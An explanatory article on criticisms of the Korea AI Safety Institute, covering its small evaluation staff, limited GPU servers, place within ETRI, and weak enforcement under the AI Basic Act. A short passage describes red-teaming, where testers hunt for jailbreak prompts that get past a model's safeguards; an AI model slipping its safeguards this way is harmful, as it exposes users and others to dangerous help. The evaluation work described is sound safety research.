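# Criticisms of the Korea AI Safety Institute: Independence, Resources and Influence

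## What the institute is and what the law lets it do

The Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI; in Korean 인공지능안전연구소) is a government-funded body that tests artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district just south of Seoul. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research institute under South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, and belongs to an international network of similar bodies. Critics say it is too small and not independent of ETRI or the ministry. They also point out that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release, and that it can test a company's newest models only if the company agrees.

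### Founding and structure

Korea's government promised the institute at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where leaders of Korea, Britain and eight other nations adopted a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The government named ETRI as the host at the same time. Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) quoted Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, who spoke of public anxiety about the new wave of AI and said the government planned to open an institute there. Korea AISI has been part of ETRI since it opened.

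ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, took on the search for a director. At a press conference on 27 June 2024, covered in Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*, Bang named Ha Jung-woo as one candidate. Ha was then head of the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, part of the Korean internet company Naver. The post went instead to Kim Myung-joo (김명주, also spelled Kim Myuhng-joo), a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. Kim still held it in November 2026.

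At the institute's launch ceremony, Kim said it would help Korean AI companies reduce risks that might hold them back abroad, "rather than working as a regulatory body", according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). At the same ceremony, 24 companies, universities and institutes, including Naver, KT and Kakao, formed a consortium around the institute and signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written agreement to cooperate that usually creates no enforceable duties.

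The institute has three research sections and a support section. According to its *Organization* page, the AI Safety Policy and International Collaboration Section studies policy, works with safety institutes in other countries and deals with AI risks to national security. The AI Safety Framework Section identifies and classifies risks, runs the safety evaluations and builds the equipment for them. The AI Safety Research Section does more basic research. Elsewhere, the institute's website lists an "AI Safety Evaluation Office" in place of the framework section. Its *AI Safety Policy* page also includes safety consulting among the policy staff's duties.

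### What a safety evaluation involves

A safety evaluation tests what harm a model could do and whether its safeguards hold. The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring the answers. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot for help with a dangerous chemical in several hundred wordings and count how often it refuses. In red-teaming, which is less structured, testers act as attackers and look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards. The Korea AI Safety Institute asks applicants for experience with both methods on its *AISI Career* page.

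Evaluators learn little from either method about an AI agent, a system that runs programs and uses outside services to carry out a task. An agent's mistake can delete a file or spend somebody's money. In *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea interview conducted shortly before the institute's second anniversary, the director explained that evaluators therefore have to put the agent in a simulated environment, give it tools and watch the whole job through to the end. In cyberattack testing, the clearest example of the change, evaluators used to give a model separate security puzzles, but now they need to see whether it can find a weakness, get into a system and reach a target there. Such runs take longer and evaluators must repeat them, so computing costs rise.

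Language is the other complication, and probably the best argument for having a Korean institute. The same model can do well on a safety test in English and worse in Korean, so a good score from a foreign laboratory is not enough to show how the model will behave for Korean users. When the institute opened in 2024, its director announced joint research with Japan and Singapore on how a model's answers change with language and culture.

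The director told 김 that the institute has evaluated models in the government's programme for domestic foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products run). It has also helped to assess AI systems at Kakao and the National Assembly before they went into use, and has studied the safety of agents with a research body in Singapore. This is a real record of testing, though mostly of Korean systems. The director said the institute still has to secure pre-release access, which is a developer's permission to test a model before the public can use it. Such access matters most for frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time.

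The director, Kim, wants specialist private firms to do much of this testing while the institute helps them reach an international standard. Judging whether a model helps someone make a chemical weapon takes different expertise from judging whether it is addictive for teenagers. The institute's work is also expanding to cover models after their release. On 12 November 2026 it and the ministry launched a group of 80 members of the public who report AI errors and hazards. The institute checks these reports and passes them on to the companies concerned. A website where anyone can file a report may follow in early 2027.

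### Ministry, ETRI, institute

The ministry controls ETRI, which controls the institute, although the formal powers at each step are less clear. The ministry chose ETRI as the host and helps set the rules on how it spends its money, as the search for a director showed. Pay limits at state research institutes made it hard to offer the private-sector salary that a leading AI scholar could expect. On 26 June 2024 the government allowed those institutes to pay staff from the technology royalties they earn. ETRI had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years, and Bang credited the ministry's decision with making it possible to pay the director. The plan was therefore for ETRI to fund the salary under a rule that the ministry had approved.

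ETRI's president is the most likely person to have made the appointment, since Bang ran the recruitment, but The Korea Times did not say who made it. ETRI is in practice the staff's employer, because the institute sends job applicants to ETRI's recruitment site and the eight people it opened with were ETRI employees on secondment. The director has asked the government to fund one large item, a testing facility that Korean companies would share and that would be cut off from outside networks. The request is consistent with the state supplying the funds and ETRI administering them, but it does not prove which of the two decides the yearly budget.

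Korean reports use two words for the institute's legal form. Some call it 부설 ("affiliated"), which suggests a body attached to ETRI with some administration of its own. Others call it 직할 ("directly controlled"), which suggests a unit reporting directly to ETRI's head. On opening day, Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* used "affiliate" and attributed the institute's staff shortage to that status. ETRI's published organisation list suggests direct control, since it places the AI Safety Institute between the ICT Strategy Research Laboratory and a regional research division, with the same sub-headings as the laboratories around it.

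"Directly controlled" is more likely to be correct, but it is not certain, because an organisation list is not a legal document. The distinction would matter mainly for hiring and money. An affiliated institute might keep its own accounts and recruit on its own terms, whereas an internal unit would depend on ETRI's management for both. In hiring, at least, the institute already works like an internal unit.

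### Article 12 of the AI Basic Act

The institute operated for almost fourteen months without a statutory basis in force. The law behind it is Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act (some translators write "Framework Act"), which merged 19 separate bills. The National Assembly's science committee approved the merged text on 26 November 2024, the day before the institute opened, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it came into force on 22 January 2026.

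The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the amendment's passage to 30 December 2025 and its promulgation to 20 January 2026, with some provisions taking effect on 22 January and the rest on 21 July. The current English version, which carries the name of the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), keeps the "AI Safety Institute" at Article 12, in the chapter on promoting sound AI development and trust. Newer Articles 22-2 and 22-3, in the chapter on fostering the industry, cover research institutes for AI technology, which are easy to confuse with the safety institute.

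Article 12 of the AI Basic Act puts the science minister in charge of the institute. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, by the security analyst Lee (2026), interprets the Act as calling on the minister to establish, designate or operate the institute, along with a separate AI Policy Center. The enforcement decree contains the government's detailed rules for applying the Act. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) refers to "designating" bodies to support AI policy but "operating" the safety institute, which makes sense because the institute was already running.

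The law gives the institute the tasks of a research body. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, summarises the article as enacted: the institute analyses risks, develops standards and technologies for safety evaluation, and cooperates with other countries on AI safety. The OECD describes the institute's purpose broadly, as a specialised body that protects citizens' lives, bodies and property from AI risks.

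These accounts of Article 12 mention no power to inspect companies, compel them to hand anything over or punish them. ITIF asks the Assembly to amend the article so that the institute may evaluate AI systems already in use and publish its findings, which suggests that the article does not plainly authorise such work. The director likewise says that the institute supplies evidence but does not approve or halt releases; companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous function. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the institute would "oversee" safety assessments, which suggests more authority than the institute has.

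The Act gives enforcement powers to the ministry. Under Article 40, the ministry may investigate a suspected breach, inspect a company's premises, demand data and order the company to correct the breach, according to *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank on data protection and AI. A company that ignores such an order can be fined up to 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars), although the ministry announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year. Article 39 lets the ministry entrust some of its duties to outside bodies, but the examples ITIF cites from the draft decree are tasks such as surveying the industry and running expert committees, not inspections.

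The Act's main safety duties also involve the ministry. Under Article 32, operators of AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry. The draft decree set the threshold at 10^26 total operations. Separate duties apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the fields concerned, including medical devices, nuclear facilities, loan decisions and the assessment of schoolchildren. A company unsure whether its product counts as high-impact can ask the ministry to decide. The institute's experts may well inform such decisions, but the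 ministry legally makes them.

### Who the critics are

The institute's critics want different things. The press began by comparing its staffing with that of its much larger British counterpart. Lee reports that civil society groups want more protection for people harmed by AI and real consequences for companies. Lee also wants a clear definition of high-impact AI and higher fines. Jeon Chang-bae, head of an AI ethics association, argued in an interview with 박 (2026), *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해…안전 고민하는 컨트롤타워 세워야*, that Korea regulates AI less than the United States or China and needs a "control tower" for safety. By contrast, at least one legislator proposed delaying the whole Act until January 2029.

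## The case that it is too small and not independent of ETRI

Lee Jeong-heon (이정헌), a legislator on the National Assembly's science committee, published figures on the institute's size on 28 September 2026. The ministry and the institute had supplied the Korean numbers. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026), an article in ZDNet Korea, reports that the evaluation section had seven people. One dealt with law and norms, which left six for the technical work of testing whether a powerful model would help with a cyberattack, give out dangerous biological information or let a user get past its safeguards.

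Lee Jeong-heon, who made this criticism, belongs to the governing Democratic Party. Lee's office also collected figures for three other countries. The table shows them as 김 reported them, with each budget also given as a multiple of Korea's.

| | Korea | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 7 in the evaluation section, 6 of them technical | about 200 in total, more than 100 of them technical | 34 | 31 |
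| Planned staff | not given | not given | 80 | 60 in 2026, about 200 in the long term |
| Budget (billion won) | 8.9 | about 121.6 | about 23.2 | over 80 |
| Multiple of Korea's budget | 1 | about 14 | about 2.6 | about 9 |
| Computing | 5 GPU servers, 2 of them rented | priority access to a £1.5 billion national resource | not given | not given |

### How well the comparison holds up

The Korean figures are probably right, since they came from the two bodies with the most reason to dispute them. The staffing comparison with Britain is less fair. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) compared Korea's six evaluators with Britain's 200 in its headline. Lee Jeong-heon made the same comparison at a parliamentary audit on 20 October, according to 정 (2026), in *[2026 국감] '더도 말고 덜도 말고 딱 알맞은⋯' 정책 찾아야*. But 200 is the whole staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, including people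 who never test a model. That comparison gives a ratio of 33 to 1, while comparing only technical staff gives about 17 to 1, which is much closer to the budget ratio of 14 to 1.

Even 17 to 1 may be somewhat too high, because some of Britain's technical staff may do research rather than evaluations, while the Korean figure excludes any technical staff in the institute's separate research section.

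The American body is a more useful yardstick. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has 34 people and 2.6 times the Korean budget. In July 2026 it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for help with cyberattacks, biological risks and weak safeguards. So a national institute can do this kind of work at a fraction of Britain's size, though CAISI still has between five and six times as many people as Korea has technical evaluators. (The office's figures do not make clear whether all 34 are technical.)

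The Japanese budget figure is the least reliable of the four. Japan reached 80 billion won through a supplementary budget, and 김 describes the sum as "related" spending, which may include money for work outside the Japanese institute.

### How many people work there

The institute's total staff in 2026 is unclear, because Lee Jeong-heon's figures cover only the evaluation section.

The earlier staffing numbers suggest slow growth. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported the government's October 2024 plan to start with a core of ten ETRI employees and later recruit about 20 more, for a total of about 30. The institute opened with eight people and planned to have 18 by January 2025.

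*AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, by Sunha Bae and So Jeong Kim, gives the next staff count, 14. Both were fellows at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that published the paper. It mentions a "newly elected president" and describes the AI Basic Act as due to take effect in January 2026, so it was written between the June 2025 election and the end of that year. The institute was therefore still four people short of its target of 18 at least five months after the January 2025 deadline.

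The Korean institute may since have grown to 30 staff. Even so, seven evaluators would be less than a quarter of them, while at least half of the British institute's staff are technical. The British institute has also kept growing, from about 130 people when Korea's opened to about 200 now.

### What five servers can run

GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that run large AI models. Lee Jeong-heon's office argued that five GPU servers, two of them rented from a commercial cloud, are too few to test models with trillions of parameters properly. It made the same point about models that run without safeguards. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a server normally has to hold all of them in GPU memory while the model runs. At one byte per parameter:

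1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes)

Whether the model fits depends on the type of GPU, which the published figures do not give. A common server has eight Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in total. If the institute has servers like that, one copy of the model needs two of them. The two rented servers could hold one copy and the other three could hold a second, with one server left over. Many developers use two bytes per parameter, which doubles the requirement to 2,000 gigabytes. The model would then not fit on the three servers that are not rented, which would have 1,920 gigabytes. Splitting it across all five servers would be slow unless a very fast connection links the rented pair to the other three.

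Newer chips would ease the problem. Eight Nvidia H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to fit the one-byte version on a single server, but only 128 gigabytes would remain for the text the model is working on. Evaluators can also compress a model further, but the compressed model may behave differently from the version the public uses.

The office's claim therefore looks right, if "limit" means few copies and slow progress rather than a complete inability to run such models. Testing AI agents makes the shortage worse because it needs more computing. The servers matter most for models that the institute has to run itself, since when a developer lets it test a model over the internet, the developer's own machines do most of the computing.

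The ministry gives companies far more GPUs than it gives the institute. Bae Kyung-hoon (배경훈), the science minister and a deputy prime minister, told the Assembly on 23 October that each company in the programme for domestic foundation models gets about 1,000. A planned project to build a Korean frontier model would provide more than 10,000, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. At eight GPUs per server, the institute has 40. Some gap is to be expected, because building a model takes much more computing than testing one, but a company in the existing programme has about 25 times as many GPUs as the body that checks its model.

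### Is ETRI the obstacle?

Lee Jeong-heon says the institute struggles to recruit specialists and cannot evaluate models independently because it is part of ETRI. The proposed remedy is to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence and control over its budget and appointments.

The evidence supports only part of the criticism about recruitment. The institute hires through ETRI, and its early staff shortage is well documented. But pay is a problem across the Korean public sector. In July 2026 the ministry set up a unit to build AI services for the public, and it advertised 26 specialist posts. Eleven candidates passed, four of them withdrew, and the ministry expects to hire the other seven, according to Assembly budget papers obtained by iNews24. The normal salary ceiling for 23 of the posts was below 100 million won a year. AI developers in Korea with more than 12 years'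 experience earned about 107 million won on average in early 2025, and some at large companies make 200 million with bonuses.

ETRI may have an advantage in recruitment, because it can pay staff from its technology royalties. An independent institute on civil-service pay could find it harder to recruit than the current one does. Lee Jeong-heon's amendment would help if control of the budget included freedom to set salaries and the budget were large enough to pay them. The complaint that the institute is not independent is still sound in one respect, because the royalties belong to ETRI and the institute depends on ETRI's management for any benefit from them.

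The argument about independent judgement concerns the institute's position inside ETRI, which has two AI research laboratories of its own and earns royalties from technology it develops. If the institute had to test a product that used ETRI's technology, its staff would be judging their employer's work. This conflict of interest is plausible, but it is an inference from ETRI's business, and there is no known case of it. Lee Jeong-heon has not pointed to an evaluation that ETRI changed or suppressed.

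Lee Jeong-heon does not appear to have turned the proposal into a bill. ZDNet Korea reported it in both September and October as a call for an amendment. Legislators had proposed nine other amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August, but none of those described in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) would make the institute independent.

### Testing models that the ministry pays for

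The institute's ties to the ministry create a larger conflict of interest than its ties to ETRI, and separating it from ETRI would not remove them. The ministry funds the domestic foundation models that the institute has evaluated, and it chooses which companies stay in the programme after each round. A bad result would reflect poorly on a project that the ministry wants to succeed.

Bae, the minister, has a good deal of political credit at stake. On 6 October he told the Assembly that the programme's second round had strengthened Korea's position as the world's third AI power, according to 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다*. At the same hearing he said that he had proposed the separate frontier project himself, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*. By late October the plan was to fund that project with 5 trillion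 won of public money and 11 trillion from private investors.

This criticism is an inference from who funds the models and who tests them. Neither Lee Jeong-heon nor the CSIS paper makes it, and it does not show that the ministry has influenced a result. The ministry also has a reason to want honest tests, because a dangerous fault found after release would embarrass it more than one found before. State funding alone does not disqualify an evaluator, since Britain's institute is also part of the government. But much of that institute's work is on models from companies such as Google, whose success is not a British ministry's project.

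The director's ambitions make the institute's independence more important. Kim told ZDNet Korea in October that Korea would be willing to evaluate American and Chinese models if the two countries ever needed a third country to do it. That would work only if other governments trusted Korean results. Kim also believes Korea needs to be able to build frontier models as well as test them. That may be right technically, since people who build such models learn how they fail, but it would tie the evaluator more closely to the government's development programme.

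### The replies

The government said little in 2024 about why it preferred ETRI to a separate body. Officials visited Britain, the United States and Japan to study their institutes, and advisory and preparatory committees then worked out the Korean institute's functions. ETRI could lend staff at once and had royalty income for salaries. The institute opened six months after the government announced it, and a new public body would probably have taken longer. These are good reasons for starting inside ETRI but weaker ones for staying there two years later.

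The director, Kim, acknowledged to 김 that Britain leads in evaluation technology and said Korea is building up its abilities to catch up. Kim's other answer is to share the work with specialist companies. "The safety institute cannot do every safety evaluation," the director told 김 in November.

This would ease the staffing problem, but the institute would still need enough experts to check what the companies do, and the companies also need people to hire. Park Ji-hwan (박지환), who runs the AI-testing company ThinkforBL, says that Korea has public training schemes for AI, semiconductor and security specialists but no proper one for people who test AI's reliability. Park's company sells such training, so it would gain from such a scheme.

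Press accounts of the October audits include no direct answer from the ministry to Lee Jeong-heon. 정 reports officials' replies that day about antivirus software and research funding, but none about the six evaluators. On 6 October another Democratic Party legislator, Lee Ju-hee (이주희), made a broader complaint, asking whether the ministry was pressing only the accelerator on AI. The ministry responded that it would announce AI safety measures in December, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). In September Bae had written that Korea could not risk slowing AI development but needed brakes that work properly.

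The proposed budget for 2027 gives a better idea of the ministry's priorities. According to ministry figures obtained by Lee Ju-hee and reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026), it contains 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, 36 per cent more than in 2026. Spending on AI performance and infrastructure would rise by 116 per cent to 6.149 trillion won, which is 224 times the safety budget, up from 36 times in 2024. One project to buy GPU servers would cost 3.85 trillion won, about 140 times the safety budget.

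The ratio of 224 to 1 makes safety look worse funded than it is, because chips and data centres cost far more than evaluators. The 27.4 billion won covers deepfakes, ethics and impact assessments as well as safety testing, so the institute will get only part of it. If the institute's budget grew by the same 36 per cent, it would have about 12.1 billion won in 2027, which would pay for more evaluators and servers but is only a tenth of what Britain's institute has in 2026.

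### A separate body for national security

The CSIS paper proposes a different solution to the problem of size. It notes that the institute's 14 people had to cover safety evaluation, policy research, technology development, standards and international cooperation, and argues that this may leave the institute unable to study defence and security risks in depth. It recommends that Korea consider a second institution, with its own mandate and resources, to address threats to national security and help the armed forces and government adopt advanced AI safely.

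The legal argument for this is that Article 4 of the AI Basic Act excludes defence and national security uses of AI, so a body set up under the Act is poorly placed to examine military systems. But the six evaluators in Pangyo already test whether AI models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are among the main security risks of frontier models. A second body would have to compete for the few Koreans who can do that work, or take them from the first.

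Britain kept the work in one institute, which it renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, shifting its focus towards cyberattacks, crime and biological weapons. CSIS describes that change and warns that Korean ministries and working groups on AI security already risk overlapping. Korea has so few evaluators that it would probably do better to enlarge the existing team first and give a separate body only the military work that the Act excludes.

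## The case that a ministry for industry and a promotional law leave it without power

Even if the institute were larger and independent of ETRI, it could only report a dangerous flaw. The ministry has the power to make a company fix the flaw, but only if the company has broken the AI Basic Act. Korean civil society groups argue that the ministry is the wrong body to enforce such a law and that the Act does more to help the AI industry than to control it.

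### What civil society groups object to

Yeo-kyeong Chang runs the Institute for Digital Rights, a research group that grew out of Korea's privacy movement. In *AI Governance and Information Rights*, a June 2026 interview published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Chang described the Act as "heavily centered on supporting the AI industry". Chang said the ministry led the drafting, shut out civil society and did not consult the National Human Rights Commission, the state's human rights body. The Act provides for assessments of how AI affects basic rights, but Chang said the ministry and its affiliated agencies review these internally and without transparency. Chang proposed treating AI policy as social policy and giving the ministries responsible for welfare and equality a real say in it.

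The commission published its own criticisms of the draft enforcement decree on 21 December 2025. Eight days later, more than a dozen Korean civil society organisations backed them in a joint statement, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations*. The signatories included Chang's group, the watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD) and the digital committee of MINBYUN, an association of progressive lawyers. The commission wanted the decree to specify which uses of AI count as high-impact and to protect people such as patients and loan applicants. It also wanted the decree to make companies keep records for ten years instead of five and to require them to cooperate, whereas the draft asked them only to make an effort to do so. It also recommended deleting exceptions to the ministry's investigations that appear in the decree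 but not in the Act.

Jinbonet, a digital-rights network founded in 1998, has doubted the ministry's suitability for longer. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), its report with Chang's group, describes closed-door meetings at which the ministry told companies it had "minimally incorporated civil society's opposing views". Civil society groups wrote their own AI bill, but it reached the Assembly only as a petition, three weeks before the Act passed. MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Jinbonet, PSPD, MINBYUN and two other groups objected to the new government's emphasis on promoting AI and asked for measures on AI safety, compensation for harm and control of military AI.

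The groups have had some success. In 2023 the commission asked the Assembly to drop the principle of "permit first, regulate later" from an earlier bill, and the final Act does not contain it. Chang and colleagues also count the right to file complaints and the ministry's investigative power as improvements on the government's version. Chang's statement that the commission's views "were not reflected in the process at all" is therefore too strong for the Act as a whole.

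These groups say almost nothing about the institute. Chang does not name it in the interview, nor does the joint statement, and the Jinbonet report notes only that the minister may operate such a body. The groups criticize the Act and the ministry, which affects the institute because Article 12 puts the minister in charge of it and its findings have legal force only if the ministry acts on them. Chang's "affiliated agencies" might include the institute, but the ministry has many others. The harms these groups care about most, such as unfair hiring decisions and surveillance, also have little to do with tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a more powerful institute would not satisfy them unless it worked on those harms too.

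### Which systems carry safety duties

The Act's general safety duty, in Article 32, applies only to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Human Rights Commission pointed out that no such system existed in Korea and recommended a threshold of 10^25. The government seems to have refused, since Lee still cited 10^26 in July 2026.

A rough calculation shows how much the difference matters. Take a company in the programme for domestic foundation models, with its 1,000 or so GPUs. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is reasonable for an Nvidia H100, the time needed to reach the threshold is:

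10^26 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about eight years

At the commission's threshold, it would be a little over nine months. Newer chips are faster and some companies have more chips of their own, but the models the institute has tested for the programme are probably well below 10^26. The planned Korean frontier model, with more than 10,000 GPUs, could reach 10^26 within a year. For now, the duty applies mainly to the largest foreign models.

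High-impact AI has separate duties, but these depend on where a system is used, for instance in running a water supply or deciding on loans. Explaining how to make a nerve agent does not make a general chatbot high-impact. Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued at a government seminar on 1 October 2026 that neither category is adequate for frontier models, because they have so many uses and behave unpredictably, iNews24 reported. Companies also struggle with the categories. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, said in November that it was unclear who had which duties, and that the law lacked procedures for assigning blame when an AI agent causes harm, 김 reported.

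### What would follow from a serious finding

Suppose the institute finds that a chatbot gives usable help with an attack on a city's water supply. Under the Act, events would probably run as follows:

1. The institute tells the company and the ministry. The company may fix the fault voluntarily, but the institute cannot make it do so.
2. The ministry considers whether the company has broken the Act. A dangerous answer is not in itself a breach. The model would have to be above the computing threshold, with a developer that had failed to assess and reduce the risk, or a company would have to be using it in a high-impact field without the required safeguards. Otherwise there is no safety duty to enforce, and the decision stays with the company.
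3. If the ministry suspects a breach, it may demand documents and send inspectors.
4. If it confirms the breach, it may order the company to stop or correct it.
5. If the company ignores the order, the ministry may fine it up to 30 million won.

The fourth step gives the ministry real power, since an order to correct a breach could require a company to restrict a dangerous function. But few models qualify at the second step, and the fine at the fifth is tiny. The maximum under the EU's AI Act, 35 million euros, is about 2,000 times as much. 박 reports that Jeon Chang-bae, the head of the AI ethics association, calls the Korean penalties a slap on the wrist.

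No fine applies directly to releasing an unsafe model. *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* (Lee, 2025) lists four offences: failing to tell users about high-impact AI, failing to appoint a Korean representative, disobeying an order, and leaks of sensitive information by members of the national AI committee. The law firm Cooley (2026) adds refusing an inspection.

Even these fines are suspended until at least 22 January 2027. The suspension may also cover investigations, in which case the process would currently end at the second step. CoinGeek, citing The Korea Herald, reported that the ministry would not investigate during the grace period, but Cooley and Lee mention only fines. Lee opposes extending the suspension and recommends phasing in enforcement, with higher penalties.

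The ministry has more power over some Korean developers than the Act gives it, because it decides which companies stay in the foundation-model programme. A company that might lose access to 1,000 GPUs has far more reason to fix a fault than one facing a fine of 20,000 dollars. Foreign developers are not in the programme, so the law's weakness matters most for their models, which are also the most capable.

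### The reply that it is not a regulator

The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, has never claimed that it should have such powers. Asia Business Daily reported that Kim called it "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" at the opening. In November 2026, Kim still held that it should supply evidence and leave decisions to others. The director also told 김 that testing in Korea should not add to companies' burdens, and that the aim is for other countries to accept Korean results.

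The best argument for this design is that companies cooperate more readily with a body that cannot punish them. A developer can show an adviser an embarrassing fault and get help with it, but would probably show a regulator as little as it legally could. The institute's consortium and its work with Kakao are some evidence for this in Korea. Companies would also have a commercial reason to cooperate if foreign regulators came to accept the institute's results.

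Britain has used a similar argument against legislation. On 7 December 2026 AI Post, a Korean news site, reported that Britain was ruling out an AI law of its own because such a law would probably only deprive the country of access to the most advanced AI. That concern would also apply to Korea, as a smaller market.

But the Korean record also counts against the argument. Kim told 김 that companies do not give the institute access just because it wants to run a test, and that it will need diplomacy and new rules to get it. The institute's lack of power to punish is meant to encourage companies to cooperate, but after two years it has not been enough to win that cooperation.

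The institute is also less separate from the regulator than the argument requires. The same minister oversees both the institute and enforcement, so a cautious company could reasonably assume that whatever it shows the institute will reach the ministry. Published accounts of Article 12 mention no rule to prevent this. The institute's place in a ministry with enforcement powers may therefore discourage companies from cooperating, even though the institute itself cannot compel them to do anything.

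The case for cooperation supports keeping the power to issue fines away from the institute, but it does not rule out stronger duties for companies. It is also a poor reason for having a law under which the institute's most serious findings might lead to nothing. The Assembly could require developers of the largest models to submit them for testing, have the institute report its findings, and give another body the power to punish. ZDNet Korea reported in November that the EU and several American states had turned voluntary safety practices into legal duties, and that Australia was planning a law on risk assessment and incident reporting.

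Bae, the science minister, argued for pressing ahead because a country that is still catching up, unlike one in the lead, is in no position to slow down, according to *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지* (박, 2026). Bae also wants working brakes, which under the current law would be the orders and fines described above.

### The view that the Act already regulates too much

Industry groups see the same law as a threat. The Korea Internet Corporations Association argued in a paper five days after the Act passed that companies cannot tell early in development whether a product will count as high-impact, and that risk assessments and certification would slow down releases. It also objected that the ministry can start an investigation based only on a complaint, according to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. The right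 to complain is one of the provisions that Chang and colleagues welcome.

The complaint about vagueness is well founded, and civil society groups share it. A survey in December 2025 found that 98 per cent of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. The objection to the ministry's powers is weaker while fines are suspended. The maximum fine of 30 million won is hardly excessive for a large company, though it might be a burden for a start-up.

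ITIF agrees that the Act is too heavy, but its proposals would help the institute. It argues that computing power is a poor guide to risk and wants the Assembly to remove the computing-power threshold from Article 32. In its place, ITIF wants Article 12 to authorise the institute to test systems already in use, concentrating on high-impact sectors. ITIF's *Regulations Risk AI Framework Act’s Strengths and Global Best Practice Potential* (2025) describes this change to Article 12 as strengthening the institute's authority. Ministries responsible for particular sectors would set measurable standards, and the state's measurement institute would design the tests for meeting them.

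ITIF's proposal would address one of the Act's faults, since a model can be dangerous without reaching 10^26 operations. Its weakness is that testing would come after release. That is reasonable for a loan-scoring system, whose errors a company can find and correct, but much less suitable for a model that helps people make biological weapons. One successful misuse could be catastrophic, and a developer cannot recall a model whose files anyone can download. The proposal would make the institute more useful against everyday harms but would remove the only safety duty aimed at the largest models.

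### Bills and plans for new powers

Of the nine amendments legislators proposed last summer, Kim Sung-won's would do the most to change what happens after a serious finding. Kim, of the opposition People Power Party, introduced the bill with nine colleagues on 3 August. 안 reported that it would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The ministry would then no longer depend on the computing threshold or on where someone uses a model. 안 does not mention a role for the institute, although designating a model would require the kind of evidence the institute produces.

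A bill from Kim Hyun, a Democratic Party legislator, would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems. On 7 August, two of the nine bills were open for public comment and the other seven were with the Assembly's science committee. There has been no sign of a vote since.

On 6 November the government's National AI Strategy Committee adopted a legislative framework under which ministries are to amend the AI Basic Act and other current laws before proposing new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Defence and national security, which the Act excludes, are to have separate legislation. The framework is in force as guidance, but it gives neither the institute nor the ministry any new power. It makes an amendment such as Kim Sung-won's, or Lee Jeong-heon's proposal for an independent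 institute, more likely than a new law on frontier models.

Jeon Chang-bae would move part of the responsibility from the ministry to a national AI ethics committee under the prime minister's office. Jeon wants to begin with voluntary guidelines and use the law where those fail, so the committee would not necessarily be a tough regulator.

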